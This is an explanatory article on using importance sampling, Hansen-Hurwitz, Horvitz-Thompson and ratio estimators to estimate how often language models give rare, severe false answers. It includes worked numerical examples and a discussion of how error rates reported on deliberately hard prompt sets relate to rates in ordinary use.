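# Importance sampling and targeted oversampling for estimating rare, severe AI falsehoods

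## Why does random sampling struggle to measure rare, severe falsehoods?

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating how common something is in a population from a sample that deliberately over-represents part of it. Researchers draw some items more often than they really occur, record how much more often, and correct for the difference when calculating the estimate. Physicists and survey statisticians developed the method in the 1940s and early 1950s. It suits auditing language models (the AI systems that write a chatbot's answers) because the answers that worry auditors most, false statements that could get somebody hurt, are also among the rarest.

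A low rate of severe falsehoods can still produce many bad answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that rare but severe failures can matter in practice because companies deploy these models at such large scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerously false answer to 3 queries in 10,000. At ten million queries a day, that is 3,000 dangerously false answers. An auditor could estimate the rate by checking the answers to randomly chosen queries, but distinguishing a rate of 3 in 10,000 from 1 or 10 in 10,000 takes far more checking than anyone is likely to pay for.

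### What the auditor wants to know

A severe falsehood here means a false statement that could cause serious harm if someone believed it. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, decides which answers contain one, using a fixed written standard so that different labellers count the same things. Some cases are borderline. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and one answer included the claim that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The call is free, and someone who believed otherwise might wait too long before calling. The auditor has to decide whether such claims count as severe before looking at the data, or the rate will depend on who did the labelling.

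Plain falsehoods are much more common than severe ones. In that study, 21% of the claims that annotators could confirm or refute were false, although the questions came from misinformation and most of the models were from 2023 and 2024.

The population rate is the share of all queries in actual use that receive a severe falsehood. Social media companies measure a similar quantity. Facebook, in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, counts views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, Liu treats the weighting as a choice to make at the outset. Videos can be weighted equally, to measure uploads, or by their share of views, to measure what people watch. These weights are the target distribution,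 p. For a language model, p is the frequency of each query in the use that the estimate should describe, so a question that 500 people asked counts 500 times.

Language models complicate measurement because they can answer the same query well one time and badly the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the card. An auditor who works from logs can avoid the problem by judging the answer each user received.

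### The price of a checked answer

Checking every answer is too expensive, as the costs published by Niwa and colleagues suggest. Each answer contained 11.3 separate claims on average, and three annotators judged each claim independently after reading up to ten web pages. This took about $7.50 and nine minutes of labour per claim, or 294 hours in total for answers to 85 questions. Each answer therefore required roughly $86 and an hour and three-quarters of labour. At that rate, checking 5,000 answers would cost $430,000 and take more than 8,600 hours. Using one annotator instead of three would cut both figures to about a third but make the judgments somewhat less reliable. Even with three, the annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had.

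Checking medical claims requires people who are harder to find. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a medical expert went through ten research abstracts per claim, ranked the evidence by relevance and quality, judged whether the claim held up, and wrote an explanation.

Automated fact-checkers are far cheaper than human ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested two of them on 786 facts from model-written biographies. SAFE cost $0.49 per response and agreed with the human majority on 84% of the facts. BAFE, a leaner design, agreed on 89%. Even BAFE therefore disagreed with the human majority on about one fact in nine, which makes it too unreliable to count, without human help, falsehoods that occur in one answer in several thousand.

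### A constructed example

This hypothetical example uses round numbers so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. An auditor has a log of 1,000,000 queries with the model's answers but can check only 5,000. Before checking any answers, the auditor sorts the queries into three risk groups using features such as an obscure name or a request for a number. The example gives readers the true rates, which the auditor doesn't know.

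| Risk group | Share of use | Queries in the log | Severe-falsehood rate | Severe falsehoods in the log | Queries in a random 5,000 | Severe falsehoods among those, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 18% | 180,000 | 0.05% | 90 | 900 | 0.45 |
| Low | 80% | 800,000 | 0.00125% | 10 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| All | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 5,000 | 1.50 |

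A random sample draws from each group in proportion to its share of queries, so four-fifths of the checking goes to the low-risk group, which holds 10 of the 300 severe falsehoods. But checking only the high-risk queries would miss 100 of the 300, and the resulting estimate of 1% would apply to just a fiftieth of what people ask.

### How far a random sample gets

Write μ for the population rate. The auditor checks n random queries, finds k severe falsehoods and estimates μ as k/n. The standard error of that estimate (its typical distance from the truth over repeated samples) is the square root of μ(1 − μ)/n. For a rare event the size of the error relative to the rate is what counts, since being off by 0.03 percentage points is trivial when the rate is 10% and hopeless when it is 0.03%. Dividing by μ gives

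$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}$$

The auditor should expect to find nμ severe falsehoods, so the relative standard error is about 1 over the square root of the number found. Checking more queries reduces it only by turning up more falsehoods. A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so a 20% margin requires a standard error of 10%, and hence about 100 falsehoods. YouTube uses a similar figure. Liu says that roughly 100 rule-breaking videos are needed for a relative error of at most 20%, and reports that for the rarer kinds of violation a uniform sample more often than not contains none.

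At the example's rate of 0.03%, with Niwa and colleagues' cost of $86 an answer, the formula gives this:

| Severe falsehoods found, on average | Relative standard error | 95% margin | Random queries to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | ±160% | 5,000 | $430,000 |
| 10 | 32% | ±62% | 33,000 | $2.9 million |
| 25 | 20% | ±39% | 83,000 | $7.2 million |
| 100 | 10% | ±20% | 333,000 | $29 million |

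(The formula assumes that the auditor may draw the same query twice. Without repeats, a log of only a million queries would bring the last row down to 250,000 checks, which is hardly more affordable.)

The ±160% should not be taken literally, since a rate cannot fall below zero. With 5,000 queries, the auditor finds no severe falsehoods 22% of the time, one 33% of the time, two 25% of the time and three or more 19% of the time. Each find adds 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, so the auditor can report 0%, 0.02%, 0.04%, 0.06% and so on, but never the true value of 0.03%.

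Comparing two versions of a model is even harder. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The same calculation gives about 124,000 prompts per version for a drop from 0.03% to 0.015%.

### When the sample comes up empty

An auditor who finds nothing has still learned something, and a short calculation turns it into a number. If the population rate is μ and the draws are independent, the chance of finding no severe falsehood in n checks is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself n times. The higher the rate, the smaller that chance. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance:

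$$(1-\mu)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-\mu)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.00\;\Rightarrow\;\mu\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step relies on ln(1 − μ) being very close to −μ when μ is small. The result is called the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in a series of operations, provided the series had more than 30 patients. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975 and its origin is unknown, though Kaur credits the formal version to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

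*SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses the same reasoning at the 90% level, where the 3 becomes 2.303. This avoids an interval from zero to zero, which would imply a certainty that the sample cannot support.

In the example, 5,000 clean checks give an upper limit of 0.06%, or 600 severe falsehoods in the log. The limit is correct, but it is twice the true figure. The clean result also does little to distinguish this model from a safer one. By Kaur's figures, a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 5,000 checks without a failure 95% of the time, while the model in the example, with a rate thirty times higher, would do so 22% of the time. If the auditor began by thinking that rates of 0.03% and 0.015% were equally likely, 5,000 clean checks would favour the lower rate by only about two to one. Kaur uses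 a test set of 520 prompts, where a clean result gives an upper limit of 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the 95% level takes about 300,000 clean checks.

The upper limit rises as the sample shrinks, so in drug safety a side effect that nobody has observed can appear more frequent than it is. An auditor who applied the rule to each group separately would have the same problem. The 4,000 low-risk queries in the random sample would usually contain no severe falsehood, and the upper limit for that group would then be 0.075%, sixty times its true rate.

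### Sampling unequally on purpose

To address this, the auditor can draw more of the 5,000 queries from areas where severe falsehoods are likely, using whatever indicates risk before an answer is checked. The auditor then multiplies each result by an importance weight, the query's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the auditor's sampling scheme, so that the total again reflects ordinary use.

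Survey statisticians worked on this problem first. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed that a survey can do better if it doesn't have to give everyone the same chance of selection. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, notes that Tchuprow had derived Neyman's allocation rule in 1923. In 1943 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, at the US Census Bureau, worked out how to draw clusters of a population with probability proportional to their size. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (Berger and Tillé, 2009) treats their paper as the first proposal for sampling with unequal probabilities, in a version that could select the same unit more than once. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) then addressed which probabilities give the least variance for a fixed cost, which is roughly the auditor's problem. Narain in 1951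 and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 covered sampling without repeats. Their estimator, which most textbooks name after Horvitz and Thompson, divides each observation by its chance of selection.

Physicists came to importance sampling through work on nuclear shielding. They wanted to estimate the probability that a particle would get through a thick shield, but almost none of their simulated particles did. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the method in two papers a week apart in June 1949, one by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and one by Gerald Goertzel. Both called it "quota sampling". Goertzel suggested the present name, which reached print in 1950. By then W. Edwards Deming had pointed out that survey samplers had known the method in various forms for years.

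*Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) illustrates importance sampling with dice. The chance of throwing a total of three with two fair dice is 1 in 18. If both dice are loaded so that one and two each come up twice as often, the chance rises fourfold to 2 in 9. Dividing the observed frequency of threes by four corrects for the loading, and the estimate has less than half the relative error of one from the same number of throws with fair dice. Kahn and Mann also warn that a simulation concentrating on particles likely to penetrate a shield gives a very poor estimate of how many bounce back. Similarly, a sample of queries chosen to catch severe falsehoods may be a poor guide to the harmless ones.

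## How does reweighting recover the population rate?

Kahn and Mann could correct for their loaded dice with a single division because the loading made every throw of three exactly four times as likely. An auditor's oversampling changes the chance of selection by different factors for different queries. In the example below, some queries become eleven times as likely to enter the sample and others less than half as likely, so each result needs its own correction.

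### The estimator

Let x stand for a query in the log and p(x) for its share of actual use. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer contains a severe falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. The population rate is then

$$\mu=\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)$$

The auditor chooses a proposal distribution q, which gives each query a probability q(x) of selection on every draw. These probabilities add up to 1 over the log. The auditor draws n queries independently, has a labeller check the answers, multiplies each result by the importance weight p(x)/q(x), and averages:

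$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Answers without a severe falsehood add nothing to the estimate, so the estimate is the sum of the weights of the severe falsehoods in the sample, divided by the sample size n. If the sampling distribution q makes a query ten times as likely to come up as it is in ordinary use, a severe falsehood in the answer to that query has a weight of one tenth.

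To see that this is right on average, take a single draw. Query x comes up with probability q(x) and then contributes f(x)p(x)/q(x). Adding up over all the queries that can come up, and then averaging n such draws, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[f(x)\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]=\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,f(x)\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} f(x)\,p(x)=\mu$$

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat\mu]=\frac{1}{n}\cdot n\mu=\mu$$

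Because q cancels, a bad guess about where the errors lie makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as q is positive wherever a severe falsehood can occur. The last step of the first line depends on this condition, because the sum over queries with q(x) > 0 equals μ only if it leaves out no severe falsehoods. If the auditor in the example never drew from the 800,000 low-risk queries, the estimate would settle at 0.029% instead of 0.03%, and no number of extra draws from the other queries would recover the missing 10 severe falsehoods. The error is small here because the omitted group contains only 10, but a real auditor would not know whether it contained 10 or 1,000.

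Nobody knows f in advance, so the practical rule is to give every query that occurs in use some chance of selection. Art Owen calls this a safe harbour in his lecture slides, also titled *Monte Carlo*. Pinterest follows the rule in its daily estimates of how often users see prohibited content, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company's sampling formula adds a small constant to every item's risk score, so even an item with a score near zero can be sampled.

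A failure with a positive probability of being sampled may still be too rare to appear in the sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to answers instead of queries. The method draws answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then weights each failure by the original model's probability of writing that text divided by the altered model's. The estimate is right on average, but any batch of practical size can miss failures that the original model produces and the altered model rarely writes.

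The proof also covers audits that generate a fresh answer to each query instead of judging the logged one. f(x) then varies between attempts, and μ becomes the probability that a query gets a severe falsehood, averaged over ordinary use. One fresh answer per draw is enough to keep the estimate unbiased.

### How much the estimate varies

The n draws are independent, so the variance of their average is the variance of one draw divided by n. The variance of one draw is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

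$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{f(x)^2\,p(x)^2}{q(x)}-\mu^2\right)$$

(In the YouTube account, Liu prints 1/N here, with N the number of videos in the population. It should be 1/n, the number of draws. With N at a million and n at 5,000, the misprint would make the standard error look fourteen times smaller than it is.)

Only severe falsehoods contribute to the sum, and q is in the denominator. A severe falsehood where q is far smaller than p therefore adds a great deal of variance, because the auditor will seldom draw it and must give it a huge weight when it appears. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project, which takes 18 days on average, will take more than 70. Owen first tried a proposal that made every task four times as long on average. Of 10,000 simulated projects, one carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set gave about as much information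 as five equally weighted ones. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the planned finish date worked much better, cutting the variance to about 1/1,200 of what ordinary simulation would have given.

The best possible q makes f(x)p(x)/q(x) the same for every query that can come up. That requires q to be proportional to p times f:

$$q^*(x)=\frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu}$$

Every draw then returns exactly μ, so the variance is zero. In the example, q* would give each of the 300 severe falsehoods a probability of 1/300 and every other query a probability of zero. The weight would be one millionth divided by 1/300, or 0.0003, so a single draw would give the correct rate of 0.03%.

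Auditors can't use q* itself, because building it requires knowing which 300 answers are bad, and if they knew that, they could just count them. But they can approximate it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for language models' mistakes on school mathematics problems. They start from uniform sampling and repeatedly shift q towards the kinds of problem that have produced failures so far.

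Kim and colleagues take the ideal proposal to be p times each problem's probability of failure. This minimises the variance only if each problem always fails or never does. When the outcome is partly chance, the proposal that minimises the variance is p times the square root of the probability of failure. The difference matters less for them than it would for most auditors, because they score the majority vote of up to 24 answers to each problem, which removes much of the chance variation.

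### The running example

The auditor now draws the 5,000 queries to check according to the square-root rule, with 1,130 from the high-risk group, 2,273 from the medium and 1,597 from the low. All queries within a group have the same chance of selection, so they also share an importance weight, which is the group's share of use divided by its share of the draws. For the high-risk group, the weight is 0.02 divided by 0.226, or about 0.0885.

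| Risk group | Share of use | Draws | Importance weight | Severe falsehoods found, on average | Severe falsehoods in the log that each find represents | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1,130 | 0.089 | 11.30 | 18 | 23% |
| Medium | 18% | 2,273 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 79 | 45% |
| Low | 80% | 1,597 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 501 | 32% |
| All | 100% | 5,000 | | 12.46 | | 100% |

Multiplying the number of draws in each group by the group's weight gives 100, 900 and 4,000, which is what a plain random sample of 5,000 from ordinary use would have contained. The average numbers of finds in the three groups are 11.30, 1.14 and 0.02. Multiplying these by the weights of 17.7, 79.2 and 501 gives 200, 90 and 10, for a total of 300.

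Suppose that the labeller finds 11 severe falsehoods in the high-risk group, one in the medium and none in the low. The raw share of bad answers is 12 in 5,000, or 0.24%, eight times the true rate. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{11\times 0.0885+1\times 0.396}{5{,}000}=0.027\%$$

This represents about 274 severe falsehoods in the log, when there are really 300.

The sum in the variance formula is 0.0000784. Subtracting μ² barely changes it, and dividing by 5,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0125 percentage points. That is 42% of the true rate, compared with 82% for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 19,000 checks to match this precision, which would cost around $1.6 million instead of $430,000 at Niwa and colleagues' $86 an answer. The risk of finding nothing also falls, from 22% to about four in a million.

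The gain in precision is smaller than the number of severe falsehoods found suggests. In a random sample, 12.5 of them would give a relative standard error of 28%. Here they give 42%, the same as 5.7 equally weighted ones would, because their weights are so unequal. The 95% margin is therefore roughly ±80%. Reducing it to ±20% with the same split would take about 87,000 draws. Random sampling would need 333,000, but checking 87,000 would still cost more than $7 million.

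The standard error conveys poorly how much a single find in the low-risk group can change the estimate. Only one sample in fifty would include a severe falsehood from that group, yet those samples account for about a third of the variance. One such find would raise the estimate by 0.05 percentage points, which is more than the entire true rate. If the sample above had included one in addition to its 12 finds, the estimate would have been 0.077% instead of 0.027%.

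The auditor can't reliably detect this from the sample either. The true rates are unknown, so the auditor has to estimate the variance from the spread of the weighted results. With 11 high-risk finds and one medium, that gives a standard error of 0.0099 percentage points, a fifth below the true 0.0125, because the group that accounts for a third of the true variance happened to produce no finds. *Importance sampling*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Arizona, warns more generally that the variance estimate relies on the same weights as the main estimate, so it may be wrong just when those weights make the main estimate unreliable.

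### Hansen-Hurwitz, Horvitz-Thompson and the ratio estimator

Survey statisticians call the estimator above the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. In its usual form, it estimates a total, such as a region's wheat production, by dividing each sampled farm's output by that farm's probability of selection and averaging the results. Replacing the farm's output with f(x)p(x) gives the importance sampling formula. Survey statisticians often write p for the probability of selection, which is q here. The estimator applies when the draws are independent, so the same query can be drawn twice, and it is then counted twice.

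The Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts each sampled query once, however often it came up. It divides by π(x), the probability that the query enters the sample at all:

$$\hat\mu_{HT}=\sum_{x\ \text{in sample}}\frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased for any sampling scheme, with or without repeats, provided that π, the chance of being sampled at least once, is positive wherever a severe falsehood can occur. *Unequal Probability Sampling*, from a Penn State statistics course, compares the two estimators on three farms that produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, for a true total of 42. Two independent draws pick the farms with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the draws pick the first two farms, Hansen-Hurwitz averages 11/0.3 and 6/0.2 to get 33.3. Horvitz-Thompson divides each farm's output by its π, which is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for the first farm and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36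 for the second, then adds 11/0.51 and 6/0.36 to get 38.2.

Both estimators average exactly 42 over all possible samples, but Horvitz-Thompson has a variance of 146, compared with 35 for the other. Its variance is higher here because the same farm is drawn twice in 38% of samples, and the estimator then includes one farm's figure instead of adding two.

In the example, about 48 of the 5,000 draws from a million queries would repeat an earlier query, so Hansen-Hurwitz and Horvitz-Thompson would give nearly the same answer. An auditor would normally rule out repeats, since checking the same logged answer twice wastes money. If the auditor draws 1,130 of the 20,000 high-risk queries without repeats, each high-risk query has a π of 0.0565, and each severe falsehood found among those drawn again represents 17.7 in the log.

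The distinction matters if the auditor merges identical queries, because a few may be extremely common. Suppose one question makes up 1% of use and q is also 1%. In 5,000 independent draws, the question would come up about 50 times. If the software excludes repeats, the question comes up at most once, and an auditor who still applied the Hansen-Hurwitz formula would give it about a fiftieth of the influence it should have. Liu warns of the same bias for videos, where a few hit videos can account for a large fraction of views. One remedy is to split each popular item into several copies that share its probability.

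Pinterest samples without repeats in one pass through the day's items. For each item, the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U) divided by the item's sampling weight (a number proportional to q), and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with a large sampling weight tend to get small results, so they are more likely to be kept. The exact π is hard to calculate, but Dobi and colleagues approximate it from the largest result among the kept items.

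The self-normalised estimator, also known as the ratio or Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat\mu_{R}=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The ratio estimator is mainly useful when the auditor knows p or q only up to a constant. For example, an auditor may know that one query is three times as common as another without knowing what share of all use either has. The unknown constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The estimator is slightly biased, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows, and it requires a stricter condition on q. Because the denominator has to represent all use, q must be positive wherever p is, even where no severe falsehood can occur. If the low-risk group contained no severe falsehoods and the auditor skipped it, the ordinary estimator would still be right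 on average, at 0.029%, but the ratio estimator would give 0.145%, the rate for only the remaining fifth of use.

Even with the best possible q, the ratio estimator cannot reach zero variance. Owen shows that its ideal proposal puts half the draws on the rare event and half on everything else. With 5,000 draws, the lowest possible relative standard error is then about 3%, and no real auditor gets near that limit. In the running example, the two estimators are almost equally precise. If the auditor fixes the three group sizes in advance, they are identical, because the weights then add up to exactly 5,000.

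When the auditor does not fix the group sizes, the ratio estimator is much better at measuring common outcomes. For example, the share of answers with no severe falsehood is 99.97%. The ordinary estimator of this share has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and would exceed 100% about half the time. The ratio estimator's standard error is 0.0125 points. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025), a guide for users of the statistics software R, repeats a textbook's advice that the ratio estimator is usually better when the outcome varies little, the sample size is not fixed, or the chance of selection has a weak or negative relation to the outcome. An auditor who oversamples risky queries is aiming for a strong positive relation, which favours the ordinary estimator for severe falsehoods.

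Both forms can estimate rates for subgroups. Pinterest draws one sample a day and uses it to estimate rates for separate countries and parts of the site. If the logs give a segment's total views, the company estimates the number of violating views and divides by that total. Otherwise, it uses the ratio form. Similarly, an auditor estimating the rate of severe falsehoods in answers to medical questions could use the known total if someone had sorted the whole log by subject, but would need the ratio form if they had sorted only the sampled queries.

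Neither form corrects for missing labels. Suppose the labellers check all the high- and medium-risk queries but only 800 of the 1,597 low-risk ones. Dividing by the 4,203 answers checked would give 0.035% on average, and the ratio estimator would do worse, at 0.049%, because it leaves the unchecked low-risk queries out of ordinary use. Liu recommends estimating the rate within each risk group and combining the groups by their known shares of use (post-stratification). This removes the bias as long as the missing and checked answers in each group are equally likely to be bad.

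### From a yes or no to a severity score

The proof never required f to be 0 or 1. If the labeller gives each answer a severity score s(x), with zero for a harmless answer, then the same weights estimate the average severity per query:

$$\hat\mu_s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The variance formula also carries over, with s in place of f, and the ideal proposal becomes proportional to p times s. If the auditor could identify answers in advance, an answer ten times as severe as another equally likely one would get ten times as many draws. *Importance sampling* proves a more general version of this result, which allows negative scores by using the score's absolute value.

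Severity scores usually make the estimate noisier. Suppose a severe falsehood scores 1 point if it could cause serious harm and 10 if it could kill, and one in ten in every risk group could kill. The 300 severe falsehoods in the log then score 570 points. With the same 5,000 draws, the relative standard error of the total is 73%, up from 42%. The deadly answers supply more than half the points, but the auditor expects to find only 1.2 of them and finds none 29% of the time.

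The scale can also change what the audit measures. If ordinary mistakes also scored 0.01 points each and 5% of answers contained one, those 50,000 mistakes would add 500 points, almost as many as all the severe falsehoods. A proposal that concentrated on severe errors might then estimate close to half of the total poorly. A single average can also be the same for 57 deadly answers as for 570 lesser ones. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity avoids both problems and needs no extra labels, because each rate uses the original estimator with a different definition of f.

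### Where p comes from

All of these formulas require p, which can't be determined from the query alone. For logged queries, p comes from counting, so each row in a log of a million rows has a p of one millionth. Pinterest likewise takes its target shares from the day's view counts in its logs. The resulting rate describes only the use that the log covers. If the log leaves out business customers or predates a product change, the rate doesn't reflect those customers or that change.

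Researchers without access to a log have to choose a p or narrow the question. Kim and colleagues generate roughly 100,000 variants of each mathematics problem by changing its names and numbers, and treat every variant as equally common. Their p is therefore exact, but it describes their generator rather than what people ask. For one model and one problem, about 82% of the failures involved one value, 2/7. If 2/7 appeared twice as often in real users' questions as in the generated variants, the failure rate could be up to 82% higher.

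Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, acknowledge that the true distribution of queries is unknown and estimate the error rate on a fixed pool of test questions instead. Their pools are public benchmarks of 198 to 12,032 questions. They tried weighting each question by a smaller model's uncertainty about it, but this did no better than uniform sampling. A few very large weights dominated the estimate where the smaller model was confident and the larger one struggled. Sampling within five broad groups worked better. They were estimating overall error rates, which are much higher than the rates at issue here, but the variance formula implies that a few large weights could also dominate estimates of rare errors.

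If p is known, the auditor can change it after checking the results. Suppose that high-risk queries grow from 2% to 4% of use, replacing low-risk ones. The auditor can double the weight of each high-risk result, reduce the low-risk weights slightly, and recalculate without checking anything new. On average, the estimate would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%. This assumes that the rates within each group stay the same, which may not hold if the new high-risk queries come from different people or concern different subjects.

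Prompts written by testers are harder to reweight. Suppose testers write 200 prompts to provoke dangerous answers and succeed with 30 of them, a rate of 15%. If queries like these make up 1 in 1,000 of what users ask, and fail equally often, they add 0.015 percentage points to the population rate, half of the total in the running example. If they make up 1 in 100,000, they add a negligible 0.00015 points. The test results are the same in both cases. Counting the prompts in logs doesn't establish how common such queries are, because most of the prompts won't appear there word for word. The value of q is also unknown, because nobody can say how likely the testers were to write one prompt rather than another.

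Reweighting such results therefore requires a model of how often users ask comparable questions, and an assumption that users' versions fail as often as the testers' do. The assumption is doubtful, since testers keep rewording a prompt until it produces a bad answer. It is safer to use their successes to decide what to look for in the log. If the testers got bad answers about drug doses for children, the auditor can search the log for questions on that subject, count them, and make them a separate risk group. If there are 2,000, they make up 0.2% of use, and the auditor can sample them with a known probability.

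## What does an error rate on deliberately hard questions tell us?

Many published figures on AI falsehoods come from oversampling without correction. A developer collects queries that models tend to get wrong (a hard set), runs a model on them and reports the share of bad answers. That share depends on both the model and how the developer picked the queries.

In the running example, suppose the auditor uses 90% of the 5,000 checks on high-risk queries and draws the rest at random from everything else in the log. The auditor would find about 45 severe falsehoods, a raw rate of 0.9%, which is thirty times the true rate of 0.03%. With half the checks on high-risk queries, the raw rate for the same model would be 0.5%. If the auditor checked only the 300 queries that went wrong, it would be 100%.

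### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes results on challenging prompts that test for forbidden content, such as sexual or violent material. The prompts come from real conversations and were chosen around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning what users ordinarily send.

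A later section of the card covers hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI had Astra give new answers in conversations where users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. OpenAI expects error rates in production to be much lower than on this set.

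The error rate on deliberately hard questions can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced forbidden harassment on 17.8% of the challenging prompts for that category. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary use, OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056%, about 320 times lower.

Public announcements tend to give relative improvements instead. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which introduced a new default model for ChatGPT in May, reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous default on conversations that users had flagged for errors. On high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, the reduction was 52.5%.

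The result also depends on whether we count errors by claim or by response. On flagged conversations, OpenAI found that individual claims by the larger GPT-5.5 model were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but only 3% fewer of its responses contained an error. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so it has more chances to get one wrong.

In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 for false claims on ordinary conversations from production traffic, with web browsing switched on. The version that reasons before answering made at least one major false claim in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The faster version did so in 11.6%, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. In December 2025 OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real conversations, but the hallucination sections for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra use flagged conversations.

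The 2025 figures therefore provide some information about ordinary use that the later ones don't, although a major factual error isn't necessarily dangerous. They also look very different from scores on test questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 49% for the August 2025 default model on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions.

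### The Astra figure that moved

Forlini's (2026) Fortune report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compares archived copies of Astra's launch announcement. On the afternoon of September 3, the announcement listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours, the rates had changed to 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to the original figures. The change temporarily raised Astra's reported advantage from 66% fewer hallucinations than Sol to 79% fewer.

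OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives barely any details about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

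The number of items would help readers judge OpenAI's explanation. With 200 items, 4.2% would be about eight failures and 2% would be four, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. With 5,000 items, they would be 210 and 100. Chance would then be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the likely cause would be a change to the model, the settings or the grading.

It isn't clear that the benchmark measures factual errors about the world. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" without defining it. OpenAI also says there that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. The benchmark may therefore count false claims about what the model can do and have no connection with the conversations that users flagged.

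### What hard sets do well

Hard question sets make it much cheaper to compare models. By Kaur's calculation, detecting a halving of the error rate takes about 124,000 queries per version when the rate is 0.03%, and about 3,700 at the high-risk group's 1%. On a set where the old version fails 30% of the time, 93 queries are enough. At $86 an answer, the cost per version falls from $10.7 million at the 0.03% rate to about $8,000 on the hard set.

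Deliberately hard questions also reveal failures that developers can study and fix. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so OpenAI also tests on conversations selected because they are likely to produce a bad response.

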